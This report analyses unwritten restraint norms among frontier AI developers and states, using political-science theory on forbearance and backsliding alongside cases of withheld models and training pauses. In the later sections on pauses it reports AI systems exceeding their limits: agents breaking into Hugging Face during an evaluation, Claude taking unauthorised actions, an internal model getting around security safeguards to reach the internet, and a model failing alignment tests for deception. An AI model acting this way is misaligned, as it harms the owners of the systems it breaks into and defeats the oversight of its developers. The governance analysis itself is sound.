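# Unwritten restraint norms among AI developers and states, and how they break down

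## Frontier AI developers, governments and the choice to hold back

AI companies and governments sometimes refrain from doing things they are able and legally free to do. A company may keep a finished model to itself because it could help criminals break into computer networks, or it may put off training the next one. A government may leave a military decision to a human officer when a machine could take it. A restraint norm exists when others expect such restraint and would react if it stopped, by criticising, withdrawing trust or dropping their own restraint, even though no court enforces it. Political scientists have long studied similar expectations between political parties. They call holding back "forbearance", and much of their work concerns how it erodes.

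### The companies and the governments

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. Other American companies that train their own models include xAI (part of SpaceX), Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, whose main business is the chips that most of the others use.

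The list is longer in China. Gul names more than a dozen Chinese companies with their own families of models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and newcomers can appear with little warning. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, having trained it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month the model ranked in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Three companies can watch one another closely, but in China it is hard even to say which firms would have to share an expectation of restraint for it to have any effect.

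The research group Epoch AI, which maintains an index combining many measures of capability, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Governments decide whether to regulate AI companies, and they also compete with one another, using AI in their armies and economies. The United States matters most as a regulator because the leading developers are American. Three of its states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act also covers the most capable models. China matters because the main foreign competitors are based there. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American businesses already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap, adaptable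 and close to the frontier in performance. It also accused Beijing of deliberately promoting the models to make other countries dependent on them, and attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. These are one rival's accusations against another, and they give a fair idea of the mood in Congress.

### Where a developer can hold back

A developer can stop, slow down or add conditions at each of several stages between starting to train a model and letting anyone run a copy of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment involves at least three separate decisions: whether to give a few outsiders access, whether to give everyone access, and whether to publish the model itself.

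Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. They can postpone a training run, interrupt it or make it smaller. Restraint can matter even before a model has users, because many models now learn by acting, for instance by running programs on a computer, and those actions can do damage during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal to work towards and concedes that the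 same rigour will be hard to reach for AI.

The company then uses the model internally, typically for code and research. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, yet it can have wide access to the company's systems. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic's list of serious risks includes a model using such access to manipulate the training or deployment of its successors. The paper adds that Anthropic has undertaken to publish regular risk reports that also cover internal models if these pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. In early 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

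The developer may next choose to release the model to a limited group. A model that is good at finding software flaws might go first to security firms, which can repair their products before attackers have anything comparable. At general release, anybody can use the model through a website or a programming interface, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can still filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Developers sometimes pull back at this stage for reasons other than a norm among their peers, such as fear of a lawsuit. According to Gul, ByteDance paused the worldwide rollout of its video generator Seedance in 2026 after Hollywood studios threatened legal action.

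A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of studies. In an October 2026 test from the same collection, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A developer that withholds a dangerous capability thus gives everyone else some months to prepare, but it can hardly give them longer unless the publishers of open weights also hold back.

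Outsiders can see when a developer publishes a model's weights, but unless the developer tells them, they don't know whether it postponed a training run or went ahead with one they expected it to delay. A restraint norm depends on how others react, so it is weakest at the stages outsiders can't see, which are mostly early in a model's life.

### Safety frameworks and the law

Most of the limits that developers accept appear in safety frameworks, published policies that set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A company names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it and commits to having certain protections in place once a model crosses a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and groups the protections into security measures, deployment safeguards, and practices that make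 the company accountable.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. OpenAI had written the threshold itself and also decided that the model had met it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which called for stronger safeguards under the framework.

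Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to produce one at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025, none of them from a Chinese developer. Eight came from large American developers and technology companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and, in draft, xAI. The other four came from Magic, Cohere, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

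Companies have written so many of these limits themselves partly because legislators do not know enough yet. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that regulates early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. Much of the relevant expertise also sits inside the companies. The other reason is political. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the document fills one page and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it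 "morally binding", which makes it a pledge, a published promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only a start, but Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled.

Codification, the turning of a norm or pledge into law, has begun. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. New York followed, and Illinois became the third state in July 2026. Illinois added a yearly outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audit duty begins in January 2028, according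 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Williams and Freund point out that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian and New York laws and for the European Union's rules. The state laws mainly require companies to disclose their limits and account for them, and leave much of the choice of limits to the companies. These laws may not last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

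### Two games

A company that limits itself has to consider that its rivals may not. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for loosening its framework in February 2026. It argued that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might take the lead. Williams and Freund were uneasy about the change but thought the problem was real.

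Many specialists worry about racing between AI developers or states. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Racing tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, 3.49 on a scale of one to five. Assuming no additional safeguards, the panel put the chance that racing would lead to catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at about 17 percent. These estimates are the panel's judgments, and no one can yet check them against experience.

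Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this kind of rivalry. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does best by racing whatever the other does, because racing wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids defeat if the rival races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this by itself, because each would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. Restraint becomes possible only when something changes the consequences. That could be a fine for racing, or the knowledge that the two will face the same choice many times, so that betraying the other now would mean losing its cooperation later.

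The assurance game changes one preference, so that a developer sure of its rival's restraint would rather hold back too, perhaps because it thinks a lead is not worth the danger of a careless race. Holding back alone is still the worst result. Each developer therefore does what it expects the other to do, and both mutual restraint and a race can sustain themselves because neither developer gains by changing course alone. The traditional illustration is Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters would all prefer to catch a stag, and will catch one if everyone stays at their post, but a hunter who suspects that the others will leave to chase a hare does better to chase one too.

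In an assurance game, good information can be enough to secure restraint without penalties. A visible pause, an inspection or a record of kept promises may persuade each side that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that learns its rival will hold back still has an incentive to overtake it.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether AI developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's new position as a commitment to adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do so or if Anthropic has a clear lead. A player in an assurance game would behave according to the first condition. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to hold back, so it too has a reason to sound willing. Developers may also have different preferences. If one would race regardless and another knows it, the second will race too, even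 if it would have preferred joint restraint. Each additional competitor is another company whose intentions the others have to guess, and China has dozens.

### Backsliding

Both games, in their simplest form, treat restraint as a single decision. In practice, restraint continues over years and can weaken through many small departures from rules and norms, with no open break. Political scientists call this backsliding, a term from the study of democracies that decline without a coup. Elected leaders and parties push their lawful powers a little further each time, and each step is small enough to defend on its own. The limit on the size of the United States Supreme Court is one norm that could be lost. The Constitution does not fix the number of judges, so a party that controls Congress and the presidency could add seats and fill them with its own supporters. Congress has left the number at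 nine since 1869, and in 1937 it declined to enlarge the court for Franklin Roosevelt, although his own party held large majorities in both houses.

This work on democracy may bear on AI companies because it also concerns rivals who can lawfully do more than they do. A developer that shortens its safety tests or raises a threshold often breaks no law, and a competitor that hears of it has a reason to do the same. Scholars of democracy can also draw on evidence from many countries and decades, whereas the oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023. The comparison is far from exact, because a party that loses an election can normally contest the next one, which makes defeat easier to accept, while a developer that falls far behind may doubt that it will get a second chance.

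## What counts as an unwritten restraint norm

A restraint norm is at work only if a company is able to release a model, may lawfully do so, and holds it back at least partly because others expect it to and would react if it released the model. A company that keeps a finished model to itself only because it lacks the computers to run it for customers, or because its lawyers advised against a release, does not meet these conditions. The same conditions apply to governments.

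The last condition is the hardest to check, because it concerns the company's reasons. *How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) explains it using a definition from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Where a norm exists, most members of a society conform to some pattern of behaviour, most expect others to approve of conformity or disapprove of its absence, and that expectation reinforces the pattern. Members must also have "shared awareness" of all this. If rivals privately wish that a developer would slow down but never let it know, the developer cannot be responding to them. The requirement of "most" is also demanding in a small group, since one defection among three frontier companies leaves a majority of only two.

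A norm, unlike a private principle, can fail because people stop expecting others to follow it. According to a review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that whether people prefer to follow a norm depends on what they expect others to do and to demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* says that people act on their beliefs about what is right only if they have such a conditional preference and also believe that others will conform. A developer may therefore still believe that everyone should hold back, but release its model because it no longer expects the others to wait. A developer acting on conviction alone would withhold its model whatever its rivals did, for as long as the people who hold the conviction remained in charge.

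### Other reasons for holding back

Incapacity is easy to mistake for restraint. Cas Mudde, a political scientist who studies populism, made this point about political parties in testimony to Canada's Parliament, published on openparliament.ca. Mudde said that parties have mostly refrained from using all their legal powers, but quite often because they did not hold all the power. His example was Austria, where the right-wing populists had to govern with a partner that could control them. Such a party looks moderate, but nobody can tell how it would behave with a majority of its own.

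Plain self-interest can also produce a pattern that resembles a norm. Helmke and Levitsky illustrate this in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (2003) with an example from Daniel Brinks. People take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, and take off their hats in church because others expect it. Both are regular behaviour, but only the man who keeps his hat on will meet with disapproval. For Helmke and Levitsky, a regularity counts as an informal institution only if it follows a rule whose violation brings some kind of external penalty. If five AI developers each spend a month removing faults from a new model because customers abandon faulty products, they are acting out of self-interest rather than following a norm.

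Restraint out of fear of disapproval counts, even if the company's motives are entirely selfish, because the harm it fears would come from people objecting to its conduct. Customers who leave because they think the company behaved recklessly are enforcing a norm, but customers who leave because a product works badly are not.

Habit is harder to separate from a norm, since both involve doing what one has always done. Whittington (2021), in *The Role of Norms in Our Constitutional Order*, suggests asking whether people would blame someone for stopping. Recent American presidents have mostly chosen Supreme Court judges with judicial experience and a degree from Harvard or Yale. Picking someone else might be unwise, but few would accuse the president of abusing the public trust. For much of the twentieth century, major social legislation regularly won votes from both parties, but Whittington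 doubts that this was a norm either. The parties' views overlapped more, and a bill often needed votes from both sides to overcome a filibuster (prolonged debate used to block a bill in the Senate) or a presidential veto. Legislators might have felt no duty to seek the other party's votes if they hadn't needed them.

The same test works for AI companies. If developers had always released their models on weekdays, a Sunday release would surprise people, but few would think it wrong. If a developer dropped a safety evaluation that it and its rivals had always run, some people would probably blame the developer, and their blame would be a sign that running the evaluation had become a norm rather than just a routine.

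Often there is too little history to tell whether a norm exists. Whittington recalls that when people disputed whether Donald Trump should keep a personal Twitter account as president, no earlier practice could settle the matter, and they were making up the norms as they went. Much of AI development is in the same position. But a norm can exist even when some people break it. American presidential electors pledge to vote for a particular candidate, and some break the pledge, as seven did in 2016. Whittington thinks most electors still believe they ought to keep their word and that others would blame them if they did not. Likewise, one reckless release would not settle whether developers had a norm against it.

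Contracts and laws differ from unwritten norms because a court can enforce them. If a developer agrees in a contract with a customer not to sell a model to anyone else, it may have to pay damages if it does. Chafetz and Pozen use the term "displacement" for the codification of a norm. For most of American history, only custom kept presidents to two terms. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom when he won a third term in 1940, and since 1951 the Twenty-Second Amendment has made the limit binding. Presidents still leave after two terms, but self-restraint is no longer needed to explain why.

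### Published pledges

A safety framework that runs to dozens of pages can still be classed with unwritten norms, because Helmke and Levitsky's definition does not depend on whether a rule is on paper. They describe informal institutions as socially shared rules, "usually unwritten", that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. People openly codify formal rules and make them known through channels widely accepted as official.

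By that standard, a safety framework is a formal rule inside the company, much like the statutes of a political party, and a manager can discipline an employee who ignores it. To everyone else, it is a promise that the company can usually amend. The promise is written down, but its enforcement is informal. If the company breaks it, people have to impose the penalty themselves by complaining, resigning or taking their business elsewhere. An elector's pledge works the same way where no state law enforces it. If a statute punishes a company for departing from part of its own framework, that part has become law.

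Writing a norm down still helps those who want to uphold it. Chafetz and Pozen note that it can be quite hard to determine what an informal norm requires, because there may be no text and no body with final authority over its meaning. A published framework supplies the text but not the body, so the company generally still interprets its own promise, as OpenAI did when it judged that Astra had crossed a threshold OpenAI had written.

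Helmke and Levitsky also sort informal institutions by their relation to formal rules, and two of their four types fit AI. Complementary institutions fill gaps in formal rules that work, as the customs of the United States Senate do. Substitutive institutions do what formal rules were supposed to do but have not done. In Mexico in the 1990s, the government and an opposition party settled disputed elections by private agreement because the electoral courts lacked credibility. A norm against releasing dangerous models is complementary where a law on frontier AI works but leaves the choice of limits to the company, and substitutive where people expected a law that never came or that nobody enforces. Helmke and Levitsky expect substitutive institutions to lose their purpose as formal ones grow stronger, so a restraint norm of this type could disappear because it had served its purpose until an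 effective law took over.

The other two types involve actors whose goals conflict with the formal rules. Competing institutions, such as favouritism by public officials toward their kin, require people to break weak rules. Accommodating institutions let people work around strong rules without breaking them, and they pose a problem for the best-known definition of forbearance.

### The letter and the spirit

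That definition comes from *How Democracies Die*, by the Harvard political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018), which describes institutional forbearance as "avoiding actions that, while respecting the letter of the law ...". They compare democracy to a game that the players want to keep playing indefinitely. Each side tries to win, but if one cripples the other or angers it so much that it quits, the game ends for both. Forbearance therefore goes together with mutual toleration, which means that rivals accept each other as legitimate and consider losing bearable. Ziblatt told the interviewer Andy Fitch that forbearance means underusing one's power. For example, the House of Representatives needs only a simple majority to impeach a president, so without forbearance one might expect an impeachment whenever the president's opponents control it.

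Hardball, the opposite of forbearance, means using a lawful power to the full against a rival. In 1997 the opposition in Ecuador wanted to remove President Abdalá Bucaram but lacked the two-thirds majority needed to impeach him. Congress instead dismissed him for "mental incapacity", which the constitution allowed by simple majority, without debating whether he was mentally impaired. In Argentina, elected presidents issued 25 decrees under a vaguely worded power between 1853 and 1989, and Carlos Menem then issued 336 in less than one term.

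In testimony on openparliament.ca, Ziblatt said that any organisation needs unwritten limits on the use of power, and he blamed polarization for their erosion. An AI company could play hardball with its safety framework. Suppose it has promised to install certain safeguards before it deploys a model, but then opens the model to ten thousand customers without them and calls this a research preview. If the framework defines deployment narrowly enough, the company has followed the wording of its promise but defeated its purpose.

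Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, finds the definition unsatisfactory for explaining why democracies survive. Levitsky and Ziblatt think that forbearance helps keep a democracy alive, so violating the spirit of a law should endanger it. But some violations seem harmless. If all hundred senators thought the filibuster served the country badly, they could legally vote to abolish it. One could argue that this would violate the spirit of the Senate, which exists partly to restrain majorities, but a unanimous vote would give nobody a reason to fear for democracy. The definition covers both harmless and dangerous acts and doesn't explain what makes some of them dangerous.

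Chile is a real case that supports the same conclusion. The Pinochet dictatorship's 1980 constitution created an extremely powerful presidency, but Chile's elected presidents in the 1990s consistently used less power than it gave them. They consulted other parties and shared offices with them under informal arrangements. Helmke and Levitsky classify these arrangements as accommodating, meaning that they followed the letter of the formal rules but violated their spirit. Most people would still call this restraint forbearance, and it probably did Chilean democracy some good.

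The definition could drop the word "spirit" and say that officials forbear when they obey informal norms as well as formal rules. Levitsky and Ziblatt often seem to use the term this way. Ingham replies that the claim that a loss of forbearance causes backsliding would then be true by definition, like the claim that a divorce would cause one's marriage to collapse. Backsliding consists of departures from democracy's rules, and some of those rules are informal. For example, the British Crown could formally appoint anyone as prime minister, but by custom it appoints someone who commands a majority in the House of Commons. If it stopped doing so, and others let it, Britain would no longer be a democracy, because the custom is part of what makes it one.

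Ingham accepts that Levitsky and Ziblatt's definition would work if forbearance were only a sign of democratic health and not a cause of it. It would also work for describing cases. But anyone who wants to predict how long AI developers will keep holding back has to watch for the same circular reasoning, such as explaining a breakdown of restraint by saying that companies stopped showing restraint.

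### Acts of uncertain legitimacy

Ingham instead defines forbearance as officials refraining from acts that democracy's rules permit, when it is not common knowledge that the rules permit them. Such acts break neither formal nor informal rules, but some observers will think they do, or will expect others to think so.

The definition relies on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No fact about politics could meet that standard in a large country, so Ingham uses an approximation. Almost everyone who is aware of the act must be confident that it is legitimate, and confident that almost everyone else is too, and so on. They do not have to understand the rules themselves. For example, when the Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, hardly any elected Republican claimed that the Democrats had broken procedural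 rules. Since Republicans had strong reasons to object, an ordinary observer could take their silence as good evidence that the procedure was proper.

Ingham's main example is the Senate's refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee for the Supreme Court. Republicans broke no written rule. Whether they broke an unwritten one depends on how one states it. Senate Democrats had earlier left some of George W. Bush's lower-court nominees without hearings, so a custom of giving every judicial nominee a hearing had arguably lapsed by 2016. A separate custom for the Supreme Court, if there was one, may still have been in force. Either way, holding the hearings would have been forbearance in Ingham's sense, because people disagreed about whether the refusal was legitimate and everyone could see that they disagreed.

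This usage is narrower than the everyday one. If a norm clearly exists and someone clearly breaks it, Ingham treats the breach as part of the decline that a theory of forbearance should explain. The political scientist Alisha Holland uses the word in a third, very different sense, to mean that officials deliberately leave a law unenforced. For convenience, this report uses the wider sense for AI, holding back under a restraint norm, and applies Ingham's argument where observers cannot agree on what the norm requires. They will often disagree, because the norms are young, many of the facts are secret, and one company's framework may permit what another's forbids.

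### How doubt spreads among the enforcers

Ingham starts from the common explanation that governments leave office after losing elections because they expect mass resistance if they refuse. But hardly anyone wants to protest alone, so people resist only if they expect enough others to join them. The threat of resistance therefore depends on citizens expecting one another to resist, and an act of uncertain legitimacy can weaken that expectation even if the act is harmless in itself.

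Here is how this might happen in AI, using invented numbers. Suppose 300 researchers at various companies and universities would each sign a public letter against a clear breach of a safety framework, as long as they expected at least 200 signatures. At first they all believe about 300 people would sign, and the companies know it.

Now suppose a developer called Alder releases a model whose test results are close to a threshold in its framework. The release is within the rules and everyone is sincere, but the evidence is technical and mostly confidential. Half of the 300 conclude that Alder has broken its promise and protest, while the other half conclude that it has kept its promise and say nothing.

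The protesters see 150 people keep quiet about what looks to them like an obvious breach, and begin to suspect that those people do not care much about safety. The quiet half see 150 people attack what they see as a proper decision, and suspect them of wanting to hurt Alder to benefit its main rival, Birch. Both suspicions are wrong, but people acting in bad faith would have behaved the same way, so neither group's behaviour can disprove the suspicion about it.

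A year later Birch openly breaks its own framework. This time all 300 recognise the breach. But the people who protested against Alder expect no help from those who kept quiet, who in turn expect the protesters to spare Birch. Each researcher expects about 150 signatures, which is too few, so nobody signs. The letter would fail even if each half still trusted 49 members of the other. Birch gets away with the breach even though just as many people are willing to enforce the norm as before, and this will give the researchers further reason to doubt one another.

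Alder could have prevented this by waiting, which is what Ingham means by forbearance. It could also have tried to show everyone that the release was within the rules, for instance by letting outsiders whom both halves trusted examine the evidence. On Ingham's account, an act does no damage of this kind once its legitimacy is common knowledge. The account also does not imply that one should always hold back, since restraint can do more harm than good.

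All this is a theory, which Ingham says researchers could test with survey experiments. It assumes that people are more willing to resist when they expect more others to join them, and Ingham concedes that this may not hold everywhere. The assumption would fail, for example, if people expecting a large protest decided they weren't needed.

### The observers of AI developers

In Ingham's main version of the theory, the observers are citizens. An AI developer has several kinds of observer, which differ in what they can see and do. Staff see the most. They may know of a model before anyone outside does, and they can object, resign or tell the press, though many own shares in the company. Customers see the product but little of the testing behind it, though large customers can insist on answers before they sign a contract. Rivals have the expertise to judge a release but also an interest in the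 verdict. Officials can summon executives, withhold government contracts or propose a law. The public knows least and acts mostly through the others, by voting and by choosing what to buy.

Whittington is sceptical about relying on the public to enforce important norms, because many political norms matter mainly to elites, and voters may not know or care about them. The two-term limit survived for so long partly because party leaders could stop a president from seeking a third term, as Republicans did when some wanted Ulysses Grant to run again. Local officials also enforced a norm in 1866, when President Andrew Johnson turned ceremonial visits into partisan rallies and local dignitaries stopped appearing on stage with him. An AI company's senior researchers and largest customers are probably the people best placed to put similar pressure on it, because it would find both hard to replace.

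Rivals fit the theory least well. A citizen who protests against a government is trying to restore the rule and needs others to join. A developer that sees a competitor release a risky model can respond by releasing its own, which requires no one's help and weakens the rule further. Rivals' silence is also less informative than Republicans' silence about the Inflation Reduction Act. An opposition party usually gains by exposing a violation, whereas a developer may keep quiet because it plans to do the same thing. Ingham's mechanism therefore applies best to staff, customers and the public, whose power depends on numbers. A government with the votes to pass a law can act without waiting for these groups.

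### Three hard cases

A developer might finish a powerful model and announce that it will not release it yet because the world needs time to prepare, when in fact it lacks the chips to serve paying customers. This developer fails the first condition, ability, so its restraint is no better evidence of a norm than that of Mudde's Austrian populists. The case is less clear if the developer has enough chips for a hundred customers and still admits none. It is then refraining from something it could do, and its reasons for turning those customers away matter. The announcement can do harm in either case. Outsiders who believed it will expect the developer to keep holding back, and will think a norm has collapsed when the chips arrive and the model goes on sale.

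A second developer withholds a model that imitates the voices of well-known singers because it fears lawsuits. If its lawyers expect to lose, the release may well be unlawful, and the company is obeying the law. If they expect to win after three expensive years in court, the release is lawful, but the courts still deter the company, whereas a restraint norm depends on other people's reactions. If the company would release the model the day after a new statute protected it from all such claims, no norm was at work. If it would still hesitate because musicians would be outraged and its own engineers ashamed, a norm was part of the reason it withheld the model. Companies will often have both reasons and may not know which one decided the matter.

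The third developer postpones a release by two weeks after outside researchers ask for more time to test the model. It loses nothing by waiting, because its marketing department was not ready anyway. If it would have waited regardless, it fails the fourth condition. If it could have gone ahead on the original date but waited because the researchers expected it to, it meets all four conditions and the delay counts as forbearance, since none of the conditions requires a sacrifice.

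The delay is weak evidence of anything more, though. A company that would drop the norm at the first real sacrifice would have granted the two weeks, and so would one that would keep it despite great losses. A rival therefore learns almost nothing from the delay about whether this developer would hold back in a close race, and would be unwise to slow down because of it.

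## Holding back models and slowing training

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several fairly fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell, so the delay cost it little money. But researchers customarily published their models, and many of them accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of it, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

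By the autumn of 2022, Google and Anthropic both had chatbots that they had not released to the general public. Google had presented its LaMDA model in 2021 but let only small groups try a limited version. Anthropic had finished training the first Claude that summer and held it back for safety testing. It later said it had not wanted to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. In December, CNBC reported that Google's executives had told staff that a chatbot's wrong answers could hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google and Anthropic opened their chatbots to the public in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already the best known in the world.

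Hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew that Claude existed, so few people could have expected the company to hold it back. Anthropic was following a private principle more than a norm, and it stopped doing so within four months of a rival's release.

### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. In tests, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair the flaws first. Apple, Microsoft, Google and about 40 other organisations joined, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

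*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail by longer than that in cybersecurity, six to seven months, so the defenders probably had a head start over anyone relying on a downloadable model. Anthropic gave up four months of general sales of its strongest model. In return, it got a great deal of attention, and many of the large companies that might later become paying customers had tried the product.

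Anthropic then released Fable, a version with safeguards. It still judged Mythos 5, the version without them, too great a cyber risk to release publicly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The week before Fable came out, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The government soon restricted Fable too. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then limited access to OpenAI's. While the government controlled access, a model's absence from the market was not evidence that its developer was holding it back.

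By September both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had also just seen what the government could do to a company whose release alarmed officials.

### Pauses after security incidents

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

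Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude took unauthorised actions during tests that deliberately ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Axios reported at the start of September that the company had paused some training. Its product teams stopped developing new features, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and pretraining researchers worked on safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026).

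Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. Rivals cannot plan around a pause that begins whenever something goes wrong and ends when the company that paused is satisfied.

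OpenAI stopped again in September. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reported that one of the company's internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. When it resumed, it ran frontier training without live internet access.

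During that pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI instead released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

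The August and September pauses came after something had gone wrong, and GPT-6.1 Astra had failed a test. A company has selfish reasons to act in such cases, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product and one that breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits. OpenAI might have done the same even if nobody had expected it to. The two companies paused within weeks of each other, but each had its own incidents to deal with, so neither was necessarily following the other.

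### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier. On November 30, Amodei proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for one.

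Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

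The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, after finding that its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous uses of a model, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause had no set end date and would last until the classifiers improved. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Outsiders seldom see this kind of internal deployment.

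Anthropic also introduced a waiting period for its own research. After training a model more capable than existing ones, its researchers will wait 14 days before using it to help improve later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better successors. Some weeks earlier, according to Constantin, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait for every company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

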